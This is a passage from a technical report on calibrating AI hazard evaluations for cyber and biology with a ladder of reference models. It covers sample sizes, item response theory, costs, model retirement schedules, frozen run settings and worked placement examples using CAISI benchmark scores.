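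They also calculated how many prompts it takes to detect that one model is slightly better than another. If the better model wins 55% of the informative comparisons (a 5-point edge), an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 617 informative comparisons. Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3 as the anchor, both more than the benchmark contains. Detecting a 10-point edge takes only 251 prompts with the most informative anchor and 341 with o3.

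Using several anchors helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. The researchers started with one random anchor, added others one at a time until they had all 22, and averaged the results over 40 random orders. Average agreement was .92 with a single anchor, and it rose and became more consistent as they added more. It must reach 1.0 with all 22, because every pair has then been compared. Adding anchors to a random first choice could therefore raise agreement by at most .08, while starting with the strongest model lowered it by .10. For a ladder, this suggests that evaluators should decide where to place their first three references before adding more.

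### What carries over to hazard tests

Suppose two models attempt the same hazard-test tasks, and we look only at those that exactly one of them solved. Under the one-parameter model, the chance that model A solved such a task is σ(θA − θB), whatever the task's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to turn preference judgments into rankings. A win rate of 55% therefore corresponds to a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 logits, about 35 CAISI points.

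Their sample sizes can then be converted into a lower limit on useful spacing. If both models solve about half the tasks, roughly half the tasks will separate them. If the tasks are spread evenly over the whole 8.3-logit range, only about 23% will. These are the approximate numbers of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing which of two models is stronger, with one attempt per task:

| Gap in CAISI points | Win rate on tasks that only one solves | Tasks, if both solve about half | Tasks, if spread over 8.3 logits |
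|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55% | 1,230 | 2,650 |
| 70 | 60% | 310 | 660 |
| 108 | 65% | 130 | 290 |
| 147 | 70% | 70 | 160 |
| 191 | 75% | 50 | 100 |

CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark has 285 hacking challenges. If the challenges covered the whole range, references less than about 108 points apart would often be hard to rank. Seven references would be 241 points apart, so they wouldn't be too close together for a test of that size.

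A badly placed reference probably does less damage in a hazard test than in a preference test. A preference test scores each model by whether it wins or loses against the anchor, so an anchor that beats nearly every model hides the differences between them. In a hazard test, a new model solves or fails a task regardless of which references the evaluators picked. A reference that is far too strong wastes money and leaves task difficulties uncertain, but it doesn't change other models' results. The drop from .957 to .818 therefore shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a badly placed reference on a ladder.

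The advice to pick "mediocre" models also needs adapting for a ladder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that mediocrity is relative to the models being compared, so the best anchor for a group of strong models is itself strong. A ladder needs references at the extremes, because new models may turn up there, and others in between, so that most models have a near neighbour. *CollabEval* (2026), which uses existing models' results to estimate new models' scores more efficiently, provides some evidence for this. In its tests on five datasets, using more anchors made the estimates more efficient, and randomly chosen anchors did slightly better than only the strongest or only the weakest ones.

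Using only ten prompts and as few as three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could estimate how informative each of the 22 anchors would be, with a correlation above .86 with the full results. A similar pilot should work well for choosing reference models. Evaluators could run the candidates on a small sample of tasks and drop any that solve nearly all or nearly none of them, unless those models are needed for the ends of the ladder.

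### Small and clustered sets of models

A ladder is also a very small sample of test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the method on simulated data like those from AI benchmarks, with few models, many questions and capabilities that bunch together. They took question parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated results under three versions of item response theory and analysed them with four estimation tools, for 18,000 conditions in all. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or their capabilities were not normally distributed.

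A ladder has both problems by design. It has only a handful of models, and their capabilities are either evenly spaced or clustered around a threshold. With a few models and a few hundred tasks, the computations should be workable, but unreliable estimates are still a concern. To address this, evaluators could first estimate the reference models' positions using a larger set of models, such as the 35 to which CAISI fits its scale, then hold those positions fixed while estimating the difficulty of new tasks.

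Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how quickly the more detailed statistical models become unreliable. They split their AI models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pulled extreme values toward typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The drop occurs because some questions happen to split the AI models perfectly, with every stronger model right and every weaker one wrong, which makes the best-fitting discrimination infinite. Such splits are more likely with fewer models and would be very common on a five-model ladder.

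Having few references also limits which faults in a link evaluators can find. Five references can expose a large fault, such as one model being a whole logit out of place, but smaller faults are harder to detect. If each position again has a standard error of 0.2 logits, five references spread evenly over 7 logits leave the size of the unit uncertain by about 5%, so evaluators would miss a unit that is 10% too large about half the time.

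Evaluators who start with a longer ladder can check whether they need all of it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) starts with a series of six Qwen3 models, keeps the first and last, and repeats its analysis with every possible choice of one, two or three models in between. Evaluators with seven references could do the same by testing all ten ways to cut the ladder to five while keeping both ends. If none of the ten changes other models' placements by more than the margin of error, two of the references are unnecessary.

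### Thin overlap in Anthropic's index

Having many models doesn't help if few of them have results on both sets of tests. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines Epoch AI's public data with its own results. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The two sources share only "a small number of overlapping evaluations and models", and Anthropic says its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

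Both indexes give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, but a score of 160 can still mean different things on each, because they use different mixes of benchmarks and little connects them elsewhere on the scale. Anthropic repeats the warning in its later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which lists that model at 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Claude Opus 5 at 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1). Anthropic also refits the whole index whenever it updates the data, so older scores shift slightly, though well within the error bars.

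The company uses the index mainly to see whether its own models are improving faster than before, and it can do that without matching Epoch AI's numbers. But a ladder has to support comparisons between evaluators, so it can't rely on them happening to test the same models. If every evaluator ran the same five references on every task set, any two sets would have five models in common, spread over the range. Those five could be more useful for linking the sets than hundreds of models tested on only one of them.

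### Three, five or seven

The cost of a ladder depends mainly on the task set. For CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI set a budget of 1 million weighted tokens, where output tokens count in full and input tokens count much less. If that budget applies to each task and a reference uses all of it, one pass through the 285 tasks takes 285 million weighted tokens. At $4.50 per million output tokens, the price CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini, that is about $1,280. Stronger references usually cost more, so the comparison below assumes an average of $10 per million, or $2,850 per reference.

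It also assumes that each reference's measured position on a task set scatters around its true position by 0.3 logits, partly by chance and partly because models are better at some kinds of task than others. To link two task sets, evaluators average the shift over all the references, and the error of that average falls with the square root of the number of references. All three ladders cover the same 8.3 logits of task difficulty.

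| | Three references | Five references | Seven references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing in CAISI points | 482 | 301 | 241 |
| Share of the difficulty range with two informative references | None | Half | All |
| 95% margin on the link, in points | ±83 | ±65 | ±55 |
| Margin after losing one reference | ±102 | ±72 | ±59 |
| One attempt at every task | $8,600 | $14,300 | $20,000 |

Going from three reference models to five narrows the margin by 18 points, and going from five to seven costs the same but narrows it by only another 10. The two new models in the invented example at the start were about half a logit, or 82 points, apart. Three reference models are too few to confirm that lead, and five are barely enough, and only before adding the errors in the new models' own scores.

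The 0.3 could easily be too low. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) simulated 15 models and six kinds of agent software, with some models better suited to particular software than others. When this variation had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the estimated capabilities correlated at .97 with the true ones. At 1.0 logit, the correlation fell to between .82 and .84. If references vary that much from one task set to another, the margins in the table grow to 278, 215 and 182 points. More tasks wouldn't fix this, because the variation comes from the models. Evaluators would have to add references or make the task sets more alike.

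Evaluators need far fewer attempts if they don't run every reference on every task. Seven references attempting only the tasks in their informative range would make about two attempts per task, or 570 in all, compared with 855 for three references that attempt everything. Nobody knows in advance which tasks those are, and NIST's finding about difficulty labels suggests that experts can't tell either. Evaluators could run the middle reference first, then send the tasks it solves to weaker references and the tasks it fails to stronger ones.

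This is adaptive testing with the roles reversed, and ordinary adaptive testing needs far fewer questions than a full test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten well-chosen questions to recover a model's score on several of their benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. Fei and colleagues used 41 of their 31,554 questions to rank models in nearly the same order as the full set did (Kendall's tau = .85). But both groups chose their questions using results from about 190 models, on tests that are cheap to run. Skipping tasks also hides odd patterns, such as a strong reference model failing easy tasks. A sensible compromise is to run every reference model on the full set of tasks once and use smaller selections for later checks.

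Evaluators also pay for reference runs once per task set. As long as the tasks and settings stay the same, they can compare each new model with stored results, so $14,300 for five references might cover a dozen releases. Making five attempts at each task instead of one would raise the cost to about $71,000.

Those sums are modest for cyberattack tests, and five references are a sensible default, or seven if the scale must cover the full 8.3 logits and several evaluators will depend on the link. But in a biology trial with human participants, like the laboratory trial with 153, every added reference would require another group of volunteers. Evaluators could run the automated biology tests on all five references and hold trials only for the two on either side of the threshold.

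## Selecting the models and fixing how they are run

Evaluators should fill the lower and middle levels of a ladder with open-weight models, which they can download, store and rerun for years. The top level usually needs a closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, because the best closed models are still about half a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Each reference should be defined as a model plus its elicitation settings, because changing the settings can move a score as much as changing the model.

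### Criteria that conflict

A good reference model is an exact version that will stay available and that every evaluator can run at a reasonable price. It refuses few of the test tasks, and few or none of those tasks were in its training data. The references should also come from different developers and be trained with different methods, so that they don't all share one weakness.

Refusals lower a reference model's score, and leaked tasks raise it. A reference that could solve half the tasks but refuses a fifth of them scores 40%, about 70 CAISI points too low, which makes the tasks look harder than they are. A reference that should score 40% but has memorised a tenth of the tasks scores 46%, about 43 points too high, which makes the tasks look easier. Averaging over five references cuts either error to a fifth, unless several of them have the same problem.

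It is hard to find a model that rarely refuses and that every evaluator can use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, but only approved organisations can use it. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two similar tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The model names for both tiers end in "latest", which usually means that the developer can change the model behind the name, as Google did with its own "latest" names in January. So the versions that refuse least may also fail the requirement that a reference model be one exact version.

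Evaluators should count refusals on the tasks they will use. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten exploit-development tasks of up to 300 messages each. It could therefore still be a good reference for exploit development.

Old models are the safest choice if tasks may have leaked into training data, because a fixed model can't have trained on tasks written after its release. But developers withdraw their old closed models first. Variety is also getting harder to find, since the strongest open-weight models for cyber now come from a few Chinese companies.

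Adding criteria quickly shrinks the pool of models. To compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with an American model on cost, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

### Open-weight and closed models

Once evaluators have stored a copy of an open-weight model, its developer can't change or withdraw that copy. Anyone can run an open-weight model, which is one reason AILuminate, a safety benchmark, requires its references to be small open models. Evaluators can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests, though the new version needs its own scores.

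Evaluators should also store a working copy of the software that runs the models, and check from time to time that it still works with the stored weights. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, prepared two Mistral models for a study of test settings but had to drop them because they hung while this software was starting up.

If the ladder includes only open models, its top model will be less capable than the best closed models. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model from June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. In July, UK AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached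 a similar figure using Epoch AI's cyber index.

That lag is about one step on the ladder. In July, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the CTF-Archive hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The gap would be about 230 CAISI points if all the challenges were equally hard, and it is probably somewhat larger because they aren't.

Closed models reach higher capability levels but rarely stay available for long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement date or an earliest possible one for nearly every model, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. OpenAI publishes a similar schedule, and as of May 2026 Google Cloud set a model's retirement date once the next stable version was out. Of the three companies, only Anthropic promises in its published policies to keep model weights, as set out in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

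| Developer | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards | Promise to keep the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | They fail | For at least the company's lifetime |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews; less if safety requires it | The standard service rejects them, though some customers can pay for dedicated capacity | None in its policy |
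| Google | Two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | The Gemini API sends some to a newer model; on Google Cloud they typically fail | None in its policy |

These schedules already affect models that would suit a ladder. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4, one of the models that may have reached the biological threshold, in June 2026, 13 months after its release. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5, which CAISI found about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro, on December 11, 16 months after its release. Mythos Preview had the best exploit-development score in CAISI's July report, but Anthropic had marked it for retirement a month earlier, without giving a date.

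Google's practice of rerouting requests is worse for a ladder than a clean shutdown. The company released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, and since October 8 requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's general release. An evaluator who missed the notice would keep recording scores under the old name when they came from the substitute. If the substitute were 200 points stronger, that reference would make every new task set look 200 points easier, and a link based on five references would be off by 40 points. Comparing the references with each other should expose an error that large, but a substitute only 50 points stronger could easily go unnoticed.

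### Who can run the top references

Evaluators can keep using a retired model's stored results for tasks it has already attempted, but they can't use the model to link a new task set that it never attempted. They should therefore run each closed reference model on every task set they have while the model is available, and arrange for someone to run it later.

Even CAISI doesn't seem to have its own copies of the closed models it tests. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, using versions with system-level safeguards turned off. If the companies shut those versions down, CAISI could no longer run them.

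One solution is for a government institute to hold the weights and run other evaluators' tasks on them. The institute has no product to sell, and evaluators could share secret tasks with it more comfortably than with a company whose models they test. But every copy of a dangerous model could be stolen. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the risk of theft is greatest for organisations that keep versions without safeguards to use in research. An institute would need security about as good as the developer's.

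Alternatively, developers could keep their old models and run them on request. Anthropic has already done something close to this with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it through the API to anyone whose request it approves, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for later models, because the cost of public access grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

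Running an old model occasionally should cost much less than keeping it permanently available to the public. In a discussion of the post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month would take negligible computing power, although reinstalling its software might add to the cost. Another expected most of the costs to remain. The first view seems more plausible for a ladder, because a single pass through 285 hacking challenges costs a few thousand dollars and evaluators could book runs in advance.

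If the developer runs the model, though, it sees the tasks and has an interest in the result. If a strong old reference model scores too low, the tasks look harder and the developer's next model looks more capable. A developer worried about triggering a safety threshold would prefer the old model to score too high. Evaluators could reduce both problems by running the agent software and the grading themselves, so that the developer supplies only the model's responses, and by getting the developer's written promise not to keep or train on the prompts.

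### What evaluators have to freeze

Two laboratories that run the same weights differently are in effect using different references. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful example of what evaluators need to write down:

| What to freeze | What CAISI did |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service |
| Number format of the weights | Used the 8-bit version, which Z.ai itself appears to serve, instead of the 16-bit one |
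| Reasoning and sampling settings | Followed the developer's recommendations, with maximum thinking |
| Prompts | Used the recommended system prompt, plus a custom one for mathematics |
| Agent software | Used the standard agent in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from UK AISI, with a modified version for ExploitBench |
| Budget | Allowed 1 million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive and 300 messages per task for ExploitBench |
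| Safeguards | Turned off system-level safeguards on US models but left trained-in ones active |
| Grader | Used another model to mark short science answers, and test cases to check software |

Small differences in these settings can affect scores. The mathematics prompt that changed GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10% only told the model to format its answer as an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

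The token budget needs an exact formula for counting tokens as well as a limit. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Total input grows quickly because an agent resends much of the conversation at every step. A run with 600,000 output tokens, 1 million tokens of new input and 8.5 million of total input uses 1 million weighted tokens but 9.1 million unweighted ones. A laboratory that read the limit as 1 million unweighted tokens would stop the model far too early.

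The tools in agent software can change from one version to the next. In September, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that edits files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. The old version was due to shut down 18 days later. A reference model run with the old version would have lost its original setup even if the model itself had not changed. Evaluators should use agent software they can store themselves, as CAISI did.

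Evaluators have less control over the settings of closed models. Anthropic removed temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, so rerunning Opus 4.6 at a chosen temperature requires an older version. Google has deprecated the same setting and, for users moving on from Gemini 2.5, has replaced a numerical thinking budget with named levels. When evaluators can't control a setting, they should record its default and the date.

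The label "safeguards off" isn't precise enough either. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic described some test versions as "low-refusal" without specifying how often they refused, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. A published reference should include its refusal rate on the task set.

Graders can disappear just as models can. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service, including the graders, to shut down on November 30. Evaluators who use a model to grade answers should choose one they can store, and should keep the original answers so they can regrade them.

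### How far settings can move a score

Parupudi tested 12 open-weight models from four families on 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks, using 26 setups that an ordinary evaluator might choose. In 24 setups, which combined four ways of presenting the question with six orders of the answer options, the model wrote its answer. The other two instead used the option the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. The weights and questions were the same across setups, and the models ran without random sampling.

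Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup. If the questions were equally hard, that range would cover about 500 CAISI points, more than the widest gap there should be between neighbouring references. Mixtral 8x7B ranged only from 48% to 66%, or about 130 points. On average, switching from the standard setup to another reversed the order of 29% of model pairs.

Four models ranked first under at least one setup. Gemma 4 31B did so in 16 setups and Qwen3 14B in eight, while the other two did so only once each, by margins of one and three questions. Changing the option labels from letters to digits alone reversed the order of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 14B, whatever order the options were in.

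A change that lowered every model by the same number of logits would not harm a ladder, because it would have the same effect as making the tasks harder. But models react differently, and related models may react alike. The scores of the four Gemma models each varied by 42 to 58 percentage points, and those of the three Llama models by 19 to 31. If a ladder were built from one family, all its models could shift together when a laboratory changed a setting, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the shift. This is a strong reason to include models from several developers.

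The size of the effect probably won't carry over to hazard tests. The models were fairly small, and some of the variation may come from answers that the grader couldn't read, which the study doesn't separate from wrong ones. Checking whether an exploit works leaves less room for that confusion. But agent tests have other settings that can affect results, such as budgets and tools, which the study didn't examine. At a minimum, evaluators should count unreadable answers, refusals and runs that hit the budget limit separately from ordinary failures.

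### Old models with new tools

A frozen setup keeps the scale steady, but it increasingly understates what an old model can do. Someone may write better agent software two years after a model's release, and attackers can use it with any model they have already downloaded. If evaluators upgraded the setup for the reference models, those models would get stronger and the scale would shift.

The best answer is to run both setups and report both results. Suppose evaluators get these scores, all on the scale that the frozen references define:

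| | Frozen setup | Updated setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old reference | 600 | 720 |
| New model | 780 | 850 |

The new model's best score is 250 points above the reference model's frozen score, but 120 of those points come from better tools that also work with the reference model. The new model leads by 180 points when both use the old tools and by 130 when both use the new ones.

The updated score also matters for safety. If the danger threshold were 700, the old reference model would have crossed it without any new release. If that model were downloadable, the baseline for what attackers can get for free would also have to rise. Evaluators who looked only at the frozen score would miss both changes.

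Laboratories should use only the frozen results to link task sets. If one laboratory used its reference's updated score and another used the frozen one, the first laboratory's tasks would look 120 points easier just because of the update. The numbers here are invented, and the real gain from new tools could be much smaller or larger and could differ between models.

Running every reference under both the old and updated setups doubles the cost, to about $28,600 for five references that attempt each of 285 tasks once per setup. Evaluators could save money by using the updated setup only for references near a threshold and for the strongest downloadable model. Some new models may not work with the old agent software, in which case the updated setup is the only fair comparison.

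### An acceptance check for new laboratories

Before a laboratory's results count on the shared scale, it should show that it can reproduce the published reference scores. CAISI does something similar when it runs an open model itself. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GLM-5.2's reported scores on GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition. It did this to rule out errors in running the models and, for GLM-5.2, to check that the 8-bit weights hadn't made the model noticeably worse.

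That check catches gross errors but isn't sensitive enough for a ladder. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points, so a fault that lowered its score by 4 points could be mistaken for chance. At scores this close to 100%, 4 points correspond to about 75 CAISI points if the questions are equally hard. Neither test involves long agent runs, so a laboratory could pass both and still have the wrong tools or budget.

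A ladder's check should therefore include agent tasks that the reference models solve about half the time. These can be public tasks, such as those in CTF-Archive, so laboratories don't have to reveal their secret ones. It hardly matters if some of the tasks were in a reference model's training data, because the check compares each fixed model with itself.

The tolerance has to be fixed in advance. For the average difference between the laboratory's reference scores and the published ones, a reasonable tolerance is 50 CAISI points, a factor of 1.33 in the odds. The laboratory should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for that difference is within 50 points of zero. If it passed whenever the difference wasn't statistically significant, laboratories that ran fewer tests would pass more easily, because their confidence intervals would be wider.

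The number of attempts then matters a great deal. Suppose both the new laboratory and the publisher run five references on 285 tasks spread evenly over 8.3 logits:

| Attempts per task | 95% margin on the average difference | Largest difference that passes | Chance that a faultless laboratory passes | Cost to the new laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±40 points | 10 points | About 35% | $14,300 |
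| 3 | ±23 points | 27 points | About 97% | $43,000 |
| 5 | ±18 points | 32 points | Over 99% | $71,000 |

Three attempts seem to be the best tradeoff. Evaluators should also compare each reference separately, with a wider tolerance, because a score that is too high and another that is too low would cancel out in the average. A laboratory that can't get access to the closed references can do the check with the open ones and ask whoever holds the closed ones to run them on its tasks.

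A laboratory that fails to reproduce the publisher's results should compare its run records with the publisher's on the tasks where the results differ. Those records can show whether the model ran out of budget, lacked a tool or refused.

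## Placing a new model between two references

Evaluators can place a new model on the ladder in four ways. They can name the references on either side of it, interpolate between those references' percentage scores, interpolate between the same scores in logits, or fit the whole item response model to the results. Each method gives more detail than the one before it but needs stronger assumptions. For most releases, evaluators should name the two neighbouring references and report the new model's position between them in logits, with its error, separately for each task set. If they have results for every task, they should also fit the whole item response model.

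### What each method assumes

Saying which two reference models a new model falls between assumes only that the tasks rank models correctly. Developers already describe their models this way. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Even this limited claim depends on which tasks the evaluator chose.

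Interpolating percentages assumes that scores rise in a straight line with capability. That is roughly true in the middle of the range and badly wrong near the ends. In these invented examples, 0 means level with the lower reference and 1 means level with the upper one:

| Lower reference | New model | Upper reference | Position from percentages | Position from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
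| 50% | 90% | 98% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.51 |

In the second row, the new model's odds of success are 9 to 1, nine times the lower reference's. The upper reference's odds are 49 to 1, 5.4 times the new model's. The new model is therefore only a little over halfway up, although it has covered 40 of the 48 percentage points. In the third row, the new model looks close to the lower reference in percentage points but is about midway, because going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2 and going from 5% to 20% multiplies them by 4.8.

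The last column uses this formula, where x, a and b are the scores of the new model, the lower reference and the upper reference, all converted to logits:

f = (x − a)/(b − a)

A second task set that is harder by a constant amount lowers x, a and b equally, so f stays the same. If the second set separates models less sharply, the differences all shrink by the same factor and f again stays the same. Evaluators can therefore compare f between task sets without first linking the sets' scales.

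Converting scores to logits corrects the distortion near 0% and 100%, but it can't recover information that is missing from the test results. An error of 2 percentage points is 0.08 logits at a score of 50% and about 1 logit at 98%.

The formula is exact only if all the tasks in a set are equally difficult. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2, the references are at 0 and 4, and the new model is at 2. The one-parameter model predicts scores of 50% for the lower reference, 74% for the new model and 94% for the higher reference. Interpolating in logits puts the new model 0.38 of the way from the lower reference to the higher one, and interpolating in percentages puts it 0.55 of the way. The correct value is 0.5, so the cruder method, percentages, happens to be closer here, though neither is exact.

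Fitting the whole model fixes this by using each task's own difficulty. With the references' positions held fixed, evaluators look for the capability θ at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number:

σ(θ − δ₁) + σ(θ − δ₂) + … + σ(θ − δ_N) = number of tasks solved

In the example, a score of 74% gives θ = 2, the right answer. The method also works when some results are missing. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive challenges and used item response theory to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set.

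To get this extra precision, evaluators have to assume that a single scale of capability covers all the tasks, that every task separates models equally well, and that once we know a model's capability, its success on one task doesn't help predict its success on another. They also need good estimates of task difficulty, because the precision means little without them, and a handful of references can't supply those estimates alone.

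### A worked example from CAISI's results

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes two current cyber benchmarks. Suppose GLM-5.2 is the lower reference and Mythos Preview is the upper one, and we want to place Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These are their scores in percent:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (lower reference) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
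| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview (upper reference) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

We can start by naming the references on either side of the new model. Opus 4.8 scored between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on both tests. This placement is least certain on CTF-Archive, where Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 9.1 points. If the ± figures are independent standard errors, that gap has a standard error of √(2.9² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points, so it is probably real. GPT-5.5 also scored between the two references on ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive it scored 4.9 points above Mythos Preview, with a standard error of 3.9 on the gap, so it could be level with Mythos Preview or above it.

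For a finer placement of Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive, we convert the scores to logits:

- a = ln(39.3/60.7) = −0.435
- x = ln(48.4/51.6) = −0.064
- b = ln(65.6/34.4) = 0.646

The position is f = 0.371/1.081 = 0.34, about a third of the way from GLM-5.2 to Mythos Preview.

To find its error, we first convert each standard error to logits by dividing it by p(1 − p), where p is the score written as a fraction. For Opus 4.8 that gives 0.030/(0.484 × 0.516) = 0.120. The other two come to 0.122 for GLM-5.2 and 0.124 for Mythos Preview. Then we combine them:

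s_f = √(s_x² + (1 − f)²s_a² + f²s_b²)/(b − a)

s_x, s_a and s_b are the errors, in logits, of the new model and the two references. The new model's error has full weight, and each reference's error has more weight the closer the new model is to that reference. For Opus 4.8 the result is √(0.0144 + 0.0064 + 0.0018)/1.08 = 0.14.

The same steps give the other positions:

| Model and test | From percentages | From logits |
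|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, ExploitBench | 0.47 | 0.51 ± 0.04 |
| Opus 4.8, CTF-Archive | 0.35 | 0.34 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, ExploitBench | 0.54 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, CTF-Archive | 1.19 | 1.21 ± 0.19 |

Percentages and logits nearly agree here because all the scores are between 21% and 71%. The two tests may agree about Opus 4.8, since its positions differ by 0.17 with a standard error of 0.14. They disagree about GPT-5.5, whose positions differ by 0.63 with a standard error of 0.19, a gap of more than three standard errors that is unlikely to be chance.

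The references also have to score far enough apart on the test in question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Mythos Preview 92.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. The formula puts GPT-5.5 at 3.3 ± 5.5, a range too wide to be useful. When the error in b − a is as large as b − a itself, even the error formula is unreliable, and evaluators shouldn't report a position.

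### Partial credit on ExploitBench

The errors of ±0.04 on ExploitBench are probably too small, because of how the benchmark awards points. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the work of exploiting a browser flaw into 16 "flags" in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are running the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining some control inside the engine's sandbox, reaching memory outside it, and taking over the program. Each tier makes the next possible. A model gets 300 turns per attempt at each of 41 flaws, and Lee and Brumley made three attempts with every model.

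Partial credit makes it possible to place a new model between two references. In Lee and Brumley's main setup, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the eight publicly available models did so on any, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored all eight at zero. The partial-credit flags separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the engine on 16 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 13 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none.

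The percentage of flags captured isn't a success rate, though. The prompt includes the patch that fixes the flaw, so nearly every model finds and runs the faulty code, which earns two of the 16 flags. The practical minimum score is therefore about 12.5%, and GLM-5.2's 21.4% is closer to the bottom than it looks. If we assume that all four models in CAISI's table captured both flags every time, and score only the other 14, Opus 4.8 moves from 0.51 to 0.58 and GPT-5.5 from 0.58 to 0.65. Both shifts are nearly twice the calculated error. Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction for lucky guesses.

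The flags aren't independent either. CAISI's standard errors match what we would get by treating all 1,968 results (41 flaws × 16 flags × 3 attempts) as independent. But a model that fails at one tier usually fails at every tier above it, and its three attempts at a flaw tend to go similarly. If each flaw counted as a single pass or fail instead, the errors would be almost seven times larger, and GPT-5.5's position would be 0.58 ± 0.25. The true errors are somewhere between these two extremes.

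Even with the largest errors, GPT-5.5's two positions differ by 0.63 ± 0.31, about two standard errors. The disagreement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the first calculation implied.

Evaluators with the full results can estimate the error better by resampling whole flaws. They draw 41 flaws at random, allowing repeats, recalculate all the models' scores and the position f, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the resulting positions is the error. This method keeps linked flags together and accounts for all the models having faced the same flaws.

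### When two tests disagree

A disagreement like GPT-5.5's could come from a reference model that is unusually good or bad at one kind of task. To check, we compare GPT-5.5 with each of the other models. Its odds on CTF-Archive are higher than on ExploitBench by a factor of 1.5 relative to GLM-5.2, 2.3 relative to Opus 4.8, and 2.4 relative to Mythos Preview. Since GPT-5.5 gains on all three, the disagreement more likely comes from GPT-5.5 than from either reference.

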